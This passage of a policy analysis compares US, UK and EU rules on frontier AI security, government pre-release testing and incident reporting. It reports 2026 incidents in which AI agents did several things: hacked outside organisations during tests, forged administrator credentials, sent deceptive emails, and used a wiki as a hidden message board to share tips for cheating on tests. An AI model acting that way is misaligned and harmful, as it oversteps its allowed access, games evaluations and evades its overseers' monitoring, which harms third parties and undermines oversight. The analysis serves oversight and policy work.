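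The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the national security implications and had not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral said it had followed research standards and minimised its access to data. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If so, Anthropic's own defences held up better than its suppliers' did. Its monitoring also partly worked, because it flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

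Model weights, whose theft worries governments most, were apparently never within reach. But a foreign intelligence service could use salary records and job offers to choose which employees to approach, so a break-in at an HR supplier could lead to an insider threat. The speed is also worrying. If a months-old startup can use AI agents to get this far in half a day, attackers may soon need less skill and money for operations that the RAND scale associates with its higher levels.

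### Who should choose the controls, and who should see them

AI companies have a strong incentive to protect model weights, which are expensive to produce. But the public has a stronger one, because the companies wouldn't bear most of the harm if a thief used their model to attack a power grid. Security also slows research, and a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind one that doesn't. Leaving the choice entirely to developers, as California does, will probably produce too little security.

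Detailed rules, by contrast, go out of date. The security appendix of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* has no specific measure for vetting outside software suppliers, the route Cathedral used to get in. The Code lets companies substitute better measures, which helps, but it should not also let them choose which attackers to defend against. Governments know more about foreign intelligence services and companies know more about their own networks, so it would be better for the regulator to specify the attacker and for the company to work out how to stop it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary specify the attacker but wouldn't require it.

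A company can't safely publish the details of its defences, but it could disclose which security level it aims for, who last tested its defences, and whether the testers reached the weights. These disclosures would be better evidence of security than a record of no known thefts, because someone could copy the weights without the company noticing. SB 53 doesn't specifically require companies to disclose any of these facts.

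The EU's AI Office receives a description of all the security measures for each model, along with any outside reviews that confidentiality agreements allow the company to share. This lets officials compare companies, but it also makes the AI Office an attractive target for spies. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of their frameworks, creating a similar collection in Washington. The bill's transparency section allows only staff who need incident reports and summaries of internal risk to see them. It should give the same protection to the unredacted frameworks, which could be more useful to a thief.

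## Giving governments access to models before release

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do, but its testers need access to it, preferably before release. The US and British governments get access by agreement with developers. The EU's AI Office can demand access, although this power is better suited to models already on sale.

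### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 briefly required developers to share information with the US federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad powers over industry. Companies had to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and report the results of their safety tests.

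The order entitled officials to receive reports but not to test models themselves. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty without a vote in Congress. California and New York later adopted the order's main compute threshold.

### CAISI's agreements

Federal testers got access through separate voluntary agreements with AI companies. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, that covered new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Because the agreements were voluntary, they could continue after Trump revoked Biden's order. When CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under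 updated memorandums, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes its current remit, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which fits awkwardly with its job of looking for dangers in American models.

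Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Chris Fall replaced him, but by November the centre again had no permanent leader, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny". The same Associated Press story, as carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The White House also negotiates with the companies and promotes their products, so it may not welcome a bad test result.

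In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause doesn't seem to cover everything. NIST has since posted a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. It has also posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the Journal's story, so Americans can read their government's review of a Chinese model more easily than its reviews of American ones.

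### How Executive Order 14409 came about

The White House had dismissed most AI safety measures, but it changed its mind before issuing the new order. Much of the change was due to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic initially gave it only to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups in late April 2026 to discuss the risks from such models.

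Officials considered several plans. One would have had the Pentagon test models that federal, state and local governments use. Another would have required a formal government review of every new model before release. Some wanted the government to get new models first but not have the power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The final order is closest to this last plan.

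The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then cancelled after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, writes that Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted", and that Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The order Trump signed on 2 June was almost the same, but it cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, while companies had reportedly asked for 14.

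### What the order provides

The order's two main parts on frontier models are a classified test and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments had 60 days to develop both, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

The director of the NSA, who makes the determination about covered frontier models, must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold on the test or deciding whether a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, and objects that nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory,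 act as independent assessors. The idea looks practical because these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, though it would add time to each review.

Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences or those of critical infrastructure. The government has to protect what it receives, with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

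None of this obliges developers to do anything, and the order's clause against mandatory licensing also covers "preclearance" and "permitting" of new models. Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plans to the rule that the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. The clause means that this section of the order doesn't authorise a similar rule for AI models, but the government keeps any powers it has under other laws.

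The order, as published in the Federal Register, counts the 30 days back from the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". People often misread this. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as falling before a model's public release.

The two readings can differ by months. Suppose the invented company from the earlier examples plans to give Model B to a group of banks on 1 May and to the public on 1 July. Under the actual wording, the government could have the model from 1 April, a month before any bank. Under the common misreading, it would get the model on 1 June, after the banks had been using it for a month. The actual wording is safer, because a trusted partner could leak or misuse a model just as a customer could. If a company releases a model straight to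 the public without giving it to partners first, the two readings probably give the same date.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and announced this two days later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people expected to see the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

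Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about a meeting with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. Unlike the order, this definition excludes open models and could cover risks well beyond hacking.

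During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could be expensive. If 2,000 engineers at the invented company relied on Model B to write code, they might have to go back to an older model for a month. The limit would also give officials some influence over how developers use their models internally, which no other federal measure does. But the government reportedly wants to receive models as close to launch as possible, so the engineers may already have used the model for months by then.

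Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, which could bring in more expertise but also leave a company unsure whose opinion counted.

Open models deserve more attention before release than closed ones, because the developer can't withdraw an open model if testers later find a problem. Excluding them therefore works against a government's aim of finding dangerous models early. The exclusion still has some logic, because anyone can test a model once a company has published its weights. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models without needing an agreement like those it has with American companies.

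It is also unclear who has joined, and there is no official list of participants. Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Forlini adds Microsoft. However, attending a meeting is weaker evidence of commitment than signing an agreement. Forlini's sources said that a variety of smaller companies also attended, while Semafor reported that the discussions generally excluded smaller and open-source developers.

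In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. The argument is persuasive because a small developer that hasn't read the rules can't tell whether to allow a month for review before a launch, or what security it would need to pass the review. Customers may also prefer models that they think the government has approved.

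The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and who can see it. No official text appears to have come out since.

The secrecy makes it impossible to check whether the framework follows the order. Several press reports say the 30 days run before release in general. These reports may repeat the common misreading, or officials may have changed the rule when they wrote the framework.

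### How voluntary is it?

The administration had already acted outside any voluntary framework in June, when it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before allowing them back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos returned on a limited basis by the end of the month, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

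The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. The company had begun working with the government on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July.

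In the meantime, OpenAI needed some form of approval for individual customers. Its executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list and got feedback, but couldn't explain how the White House decided (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). In July CNBC reported that the government would have to explicitly approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's early partners, whom the companies had previously chosen themselves, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

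The White House denies that it approves releases. An official said in a statement quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That may be formally true of the order, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products has a strong reason to do what officials ask. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has used nearly the same words.

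That description seems fair for the summer of 2026, but it is less clear that it describes a permanent system. The government restricted two companies' models within a few weeks, under pressure and before it had finished its framework. Google reported on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and there was no sign of a dispute. If most reviews go that way, the framework will look more like cooperation. If officials keep deciding which customers a company can serve, it will amount to licensing, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

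### The British institute

UK AISI, like CAISI, has to ask for access, and it agrees with each developer on what to test and for how long. It mainly looks at hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and whether users can get around a model's safeguards. To measure a model's full abilities, UK AISI needs a version with fewer filters than the one customers get, which only the developer can supply.

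The institute has much more money and staff than its American counterpart. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It publishes research papers, some results from tests of named models, and Inspect, a free software toolkit for running evaluations. It doesn't publish everything it finds, since some results would help attackers and others come from confidential work with developers.

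Mythos 5's attacks on real people in July 2026 were part of a wider failure in the institute's testing. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune, the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents.

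The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safety filters, so it is partly responsible. It is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. The episode shows that government testing has its own risks, because the unfiltered version that testers need is also the one most likely to cause harm if it gets out of a test. Before handing over a model, developers can reasonably ask how well a government will contain it.

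To its credit, the institute published the number and studied the cause. The public learned something about two leading models that their developers' own tests might not have revealed. The episode also showed why an official tester needs to be free to publish results that embarrass both the company and the tester.

The institute's lack of legal power became obvious in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The British government had no frontier AI law it could use to make the companies reconsider or to keep the untested models off the market.

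US policy may partly explain the refusals. The American order lets officials help choose who gets early access to a covered model, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. Conner likewise asks whether the framework rules out sharing models with them. If it does, an American company could have to refuse UK AISI access even if it was willing to grant it. The UK would then need the consent of the US government as well as the developers.

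The institute still has some access. Its 2 December report on monitoring drew on pre-release tests of models. But a developer that chooses which models to submit can leave out the one that worries it most, and the institute's results may then make the developer look better than it should.

### Joint testing

The American and British institutes have worked together since both were new. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. NIST's list of updates includes another joint project with UK AISI around mid-2026.

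In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI and UK AISI look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen ways around the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing OpenAI's models for biological weapons.

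Joint work also saves developers from answering the same questions twice and lets each government compare its methods with the other's. If the two teams get different scores from the same model, at least one of them learns something about its test. But both governments need access to the model, so an American rule against sharing covered models abroad would end joint testing of those models, where it is most useful.

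### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two powers that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges the provider to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can ask the Commission to make a request.

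Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this when it lacks enough information to judge whether a provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access through an API (the connection that software uses to send a model requests) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can fine a company that refuses.

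This power is stronger than anything in the American order, but it is slower. Officials have to consult, give reasons and set a deadline, and a company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. These steps protect companies from arbitrary demands like those OpenAI seems to have faced over its customer list, but because of them the AI Office might receive a model weeks after the public did. A provider could also argue that the Act gives the Office no right to evaluate a model that hasn't yet reached the EU market.

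The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026. The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, but this is weak evidence of inactivity. The Act doesn't require the Office to announce evaluations, and the Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its internal tests and safeguards. Companies have a reason to cooperate at that stage if they know a formal demand may follow.

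The AI Office also needs people who can design good biology or hacking tests for the models it has a legal right to access. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter considered the Office's safety unit too small. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the best of them may already work for the developers or for UK AISI.

### Comparing the three

| | US federal government | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
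| Can it compel access? | Not under the order or CAISI's agreements | No | Yes, under Article 92 |
| Technical capacity | Deep cyber expertise at the NSA, but a very small civilian testing centre | A large specialist institute | A small safety unit that can appoint outside experts |
| Does it publish results? | CAISI's model reviews paused in June 2026, though it still reports on Chinese models. The NSA's benchmark is classified | Yes, selectively | No duty to publish evaluations |
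| Can it delay a release? | Not under the order, but it has used export controls and informal requests | No | It does not approve releases, but it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model |

No government has all four. The EU has the clearest legal power but has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model well. Britain can do such testing, but only when a developer invites it to. The US government has done the most to delay releases but has published the least about its reasons.

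### Is voluntary access enough?

Supporters of voluntary access argue that it gets governments better information sooner. A willing developer can provide an unfinished model, remove its filters and have an engineer explain a strange result the same afternoon, while a developer complying with a legal demand may provide only what the demand lists and send every question through its lawyers. Testers can also change their methods without waiting for new legislation. The ChatGPT Agent case supports this view, since a formal investigation would probably not have led to a flaw being found and fixed so quickly.

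Companies benefit too, because they get free testing from specialists, some with access to secret intelligence, and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. These incentives explain why the biggest laboratories cooperated for years without a law requiring it.

The objection is that this arrangement lasts only while developers agree to it, and they are most likely to stop agreeing when testing matters most. A company that is behind schedule, or suspects that its model has a serious problem, has more to lose from a test than one that expects a good result. The September refusals show that Anthropic and OpenAI could both say no within a few weeks despite a long record of cooperation, though they don't show that either company had anything to hide.

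Dependence on consent can also make testers cautious, because after publishing a damaging result about one model, UK AISI still has to ask the same company for access to the next. A legal right of access would remove this incentive to soften reports. Nobody has shown that the institute has softened a report to keep its access, and its count of unauthorised actions suggests that it has not.

Compulsory access has weaknesses too. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months because it rested on an executive order, and a statute is only useful if the regulator has the staff to enforce it. A law also cannot make a developer's engineers helpful. Testers would still have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

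The two approaches work better together. A statute could require developers of the most capable models to give a competent public body access for a fixed period, say 30 days, before anyone outside the company gets the model. Developers and the body could still agree on the details of each test, as they do now. The government wouldn't need a general power to approve releases, but a company that kept its model from the testers would break the law. The main drawback would be delay, including for hospitals and banks that want to use a new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. A month is a long time when several companies release models every few weeks, so the period might need to be shorter for small updates.

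The American arrangement comes close to this in practice but lacks the legal basis. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary, while Thierer fears that officials will use it to control far more than security. Both could be right, since a company might be free to ignore the framework one month and lose a product to export controls the next. Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move the work to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", which would at least let developers and the public find out what the rules are.

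## Reporting serious incidents

Government testers have access to a model for a few weeks at most, so they depend on the developer to tell them about anything that goes wrong before or after that. The EU and California require developers to report certain incidents, New York will do so from 2027, and Congress is considering a federal requirement. Britain has no such law for AI. The most important difference between these rules is whether somebody has to be hurt before the developer must report. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside organisations' computers during tests, and none of the companies reported any injuries.

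### What each law counts as an incident

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
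- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice gives signatories between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, although the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) attributes fixed deadlines to the Act, but a company that hasn't signed the Code only has a general duty to report promptly.

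The American texts use the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

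In California, stolen model weights and loss of control of a model are reportable incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. New York's legislature passed a broader definition in 2025 that included stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment brought the wording close to California's and appears to have adopted the injury condition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no injury condition for either event.

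| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect confidential information |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under the Act | As under the Act |
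| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident, with the injury condition | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services. In urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests. Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | The new office in the Department of Financial Services. In urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Close to California's |
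| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A critical safety incident, without the injury condition | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in. In urgent cases, law enforcement | Only staff who need the reports can see them. Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
| UK | No AI-specific duty | None | None | None |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would run from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That rule is better because a company couldn't delay its report until a forensic team had removed every doubt.

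The bill's 72-hour reporting duty applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent danger, which requires the developer to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. A company could interpret this to mean that it must report the most urgent incidents to the police but not to the Under Secretary, though Congress presumably wants it to tell both.

American reports can be short. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, New York will require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Reports under the Code also include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend a report but sets no schedule for updates.

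In the UK, some general reporting duties may still apply. Under data protection law, an organisation must normally tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Network and Information Systems Regulations set the same deadline for significant incidents at essential services and some digital providers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would add an initial notice within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights alone would probably trigger none of these duties, since weights aren't normally personal data and the theft wouldn't interrupt a service.

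### Stolen weights, nobody hurt

Suppose the invented company has signed the Code and the FRONTIER Act is in force as introduced. Over a weekend, an intruder copies the 800-gigabyte file containing Model B's weights.

- Monday 09:00 (hour 0): A monitoring tool flags a large transfer. The engineer on duty assumes it was a backup.
- Monday 14:00 (hour 5): The security team finds that the file went to an unknown server, through the account of an employee who was on holiday. The company now has good reason to believe that someone has stolen the weights. The bill's 72 hours start, and the company should assume that the Code's five days have started too.
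- Tuesday 15:00 (hour 30): Investigators confirm that the intruder has the whole file. The deadlines don't change.
- Thursday 14:00 (hour 77): The report to the Under Secretary is due.
- Saturday 14:00 (hour 125): The first report to the AI Office is due.

California's law doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft hasn't killed or injured anyone. Suppose the thief uses the copy four months later to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The developer would have 15 days from discovering this to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and state officials would have lost four months in which they could have warned hospitals. The injury condition spares developers from reporting minor security lapses, but it makes little sense for stolen weights, because a report is useful mainly as an early warning.

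For this kind of theft, replacing the states' reporting rules with the FRONTIER Act's would be an improvement.

### A model that breaks into another company

In the second case, an outside testing firm puts Model B through a hacking exercise. At 02:00 on Tuesday, the model gets out through a connection that the firm should have closed, enters the computers of a British logistics company and copies customer records. An engineer notices an unfamiliar address in the logs at 08:30 and stops the test. By 11:00, nine hours after the break-in, the developer's security team has confirmed that the computers are real and identified their owner.

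The developer should call the logistics company at once, but none of the reporting rules in the table requires this. This gap is surprising because the company, unlike the officials who receive reports, can change its passwords and check for damage. The company may also have to notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If it hasn't noticed anything, that period may not start until the developer calls.

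Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's own duty to report depends on whether this incident was a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. The developer could argue that Model B followed its instructions to hack and that a badly configured test was to blame. An official could reply that a model is not under control if it spends six and a half hours in someone else's computers. The official's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the term, so a careful developer would report by 11:00 on Friday.

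The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would end at 11:00 on Sunday. If Model B weren't yet on the EU market, the developer might dispute that the duty applied. California wouldn't require a report, since nobody was injured.

The developer could have to report the incident in California if Model B had deleted its traces to fool the developer's monitoring. The clause on deception doesn't require an injury, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception wouldn't apply to a hacking test. The developer could still argue that the incident didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

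### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). On 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

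GigaLaw's *OpenAI Says AI Software Breached Security, Hacked Tech Firm* cites an anonymous source who said OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before the announcement. The Office of Representative Casar complained in a letter that OpenAI's response to Congress did not name any government agency it had informed. Both could be true if OpenAI briefed the administration but left that out of its response.

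In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI later described its models' actions in UK AISI's tests, which the institute noticed on 28 July, and an incident that Irregular reported to OpenAI on 29 July.

In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board. According to independent researchers whom Nolan cites, the agents had spent about two months there and made more than 15,000 edits, many of them sharing tips for cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. The European Commission then said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

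On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that a research model had entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal. The model had done so 84 days earlier, on 18 June, according to dates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.

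On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites, as well as Census Bureau data. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to SEC systems. Transluce, an AI research lab, said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The department found no effect on its site or databases.

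Nolan writes that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. This is probably right about the incidents involving the wiki and the public government data, but less clear for the Hugging Face incident, in which agents forged administrator credentials. OpenAI called that incident a "warning shot". A regulator could argue that the models had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California requires developers to report such deception within 15 days of discovering it, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI made a public statement well within 15 days of the July discovery, but that doesn't count as a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

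In the EU, OpenAI had a stronger reason to report the Hugging Face break-in, because it has signed the Code, which names cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on sale. If OpenAI became aware of the model's role on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July. The wiki incident is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant site full of agents' posts fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm.

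### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during exercises run with Irregular. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In the most serious case, Claude attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

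The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts a fourth case, which became public around 10 September.

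Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an unnamed outside organisation during a test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the model's internet access to another configuration error by Irregular.

California's law probably didn't require Anthropic or Meta to report these incidents. Nobody was injured, and Anthropic said its models had misunderstood their situation rather than deceived the company. Anthropic had signed the Code, so its five-day reporting deadline would have been 29 July if the incidents counted as serious cybersecurity breaches. In its public account, Anthropic names no government body among those it told, though it could have reported confidentially to the AI Office. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has no fixed deadline in the EU.

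Irregular was involved in incidents at all three companies. A regulator that received prompt reports from each could have spotted the connection and told Irregular's other customers to check their tests. Anthropic did not discover its own cases for about three months, until the news from OpenAI led it to look.

### Incidents the developer should have noticed

Every deadline in the table runs from when the developer finds out about the incident, or at least has good reason to suspect it, even if a careful developer would have noticed it sooner. A company that checks its logs once a year could therefore discover a break-in 11 months after it happened and still meet a 72-hour deadline.

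The Hugging Face incident shows how much this matters. Agents began leaving each other messages in OpenAI's systems on 12 May, 68 days before the alert that led the company to discover the incident. In late May, an internal team saw some of the messages and unauthorised internet use. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July didn't know what the messages meant, so they fixed only the immediate security problem and testing resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within days.

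Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI and the government could have disagreed by almost two months about when the 72 hours began. The government could have argued that the company knew enough in late May because some of its employees did. OpenAI could have replied that nobody yet understood that the company had lost control of the models. The bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Counting the knowledge of any employee responsible for testing or security would be reasonable, because a company could otherwise gain time by keeping its managers uninformed.

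Safety frameworks could partly address gaps in detecting incidents, because the Under Secretary's minimum requirements could cover how developers look for them. Requiring developers to review logs from high-risk tests within a few days would help more than shortening the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 48.

### Near misses and underreporting

Some events, such as the German wiki incident, cause little or no harm but show that something worse could happen. Reuters later found that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 other websites for unauthorised communication, in ways that did not amount to hacking (*Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. The company cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude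 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

None of the American definitions clearly covers these events. Under the Code, companies are asked about near misses, but mainly as background to a serious incident. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so reporting every odd action within 72 hours would give officials too much paperwork. It would be better to add counts and a few representative examples of these actions to the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send to California. Officials could then see whether models were breaking out of tests more often, even if no single case was serious.

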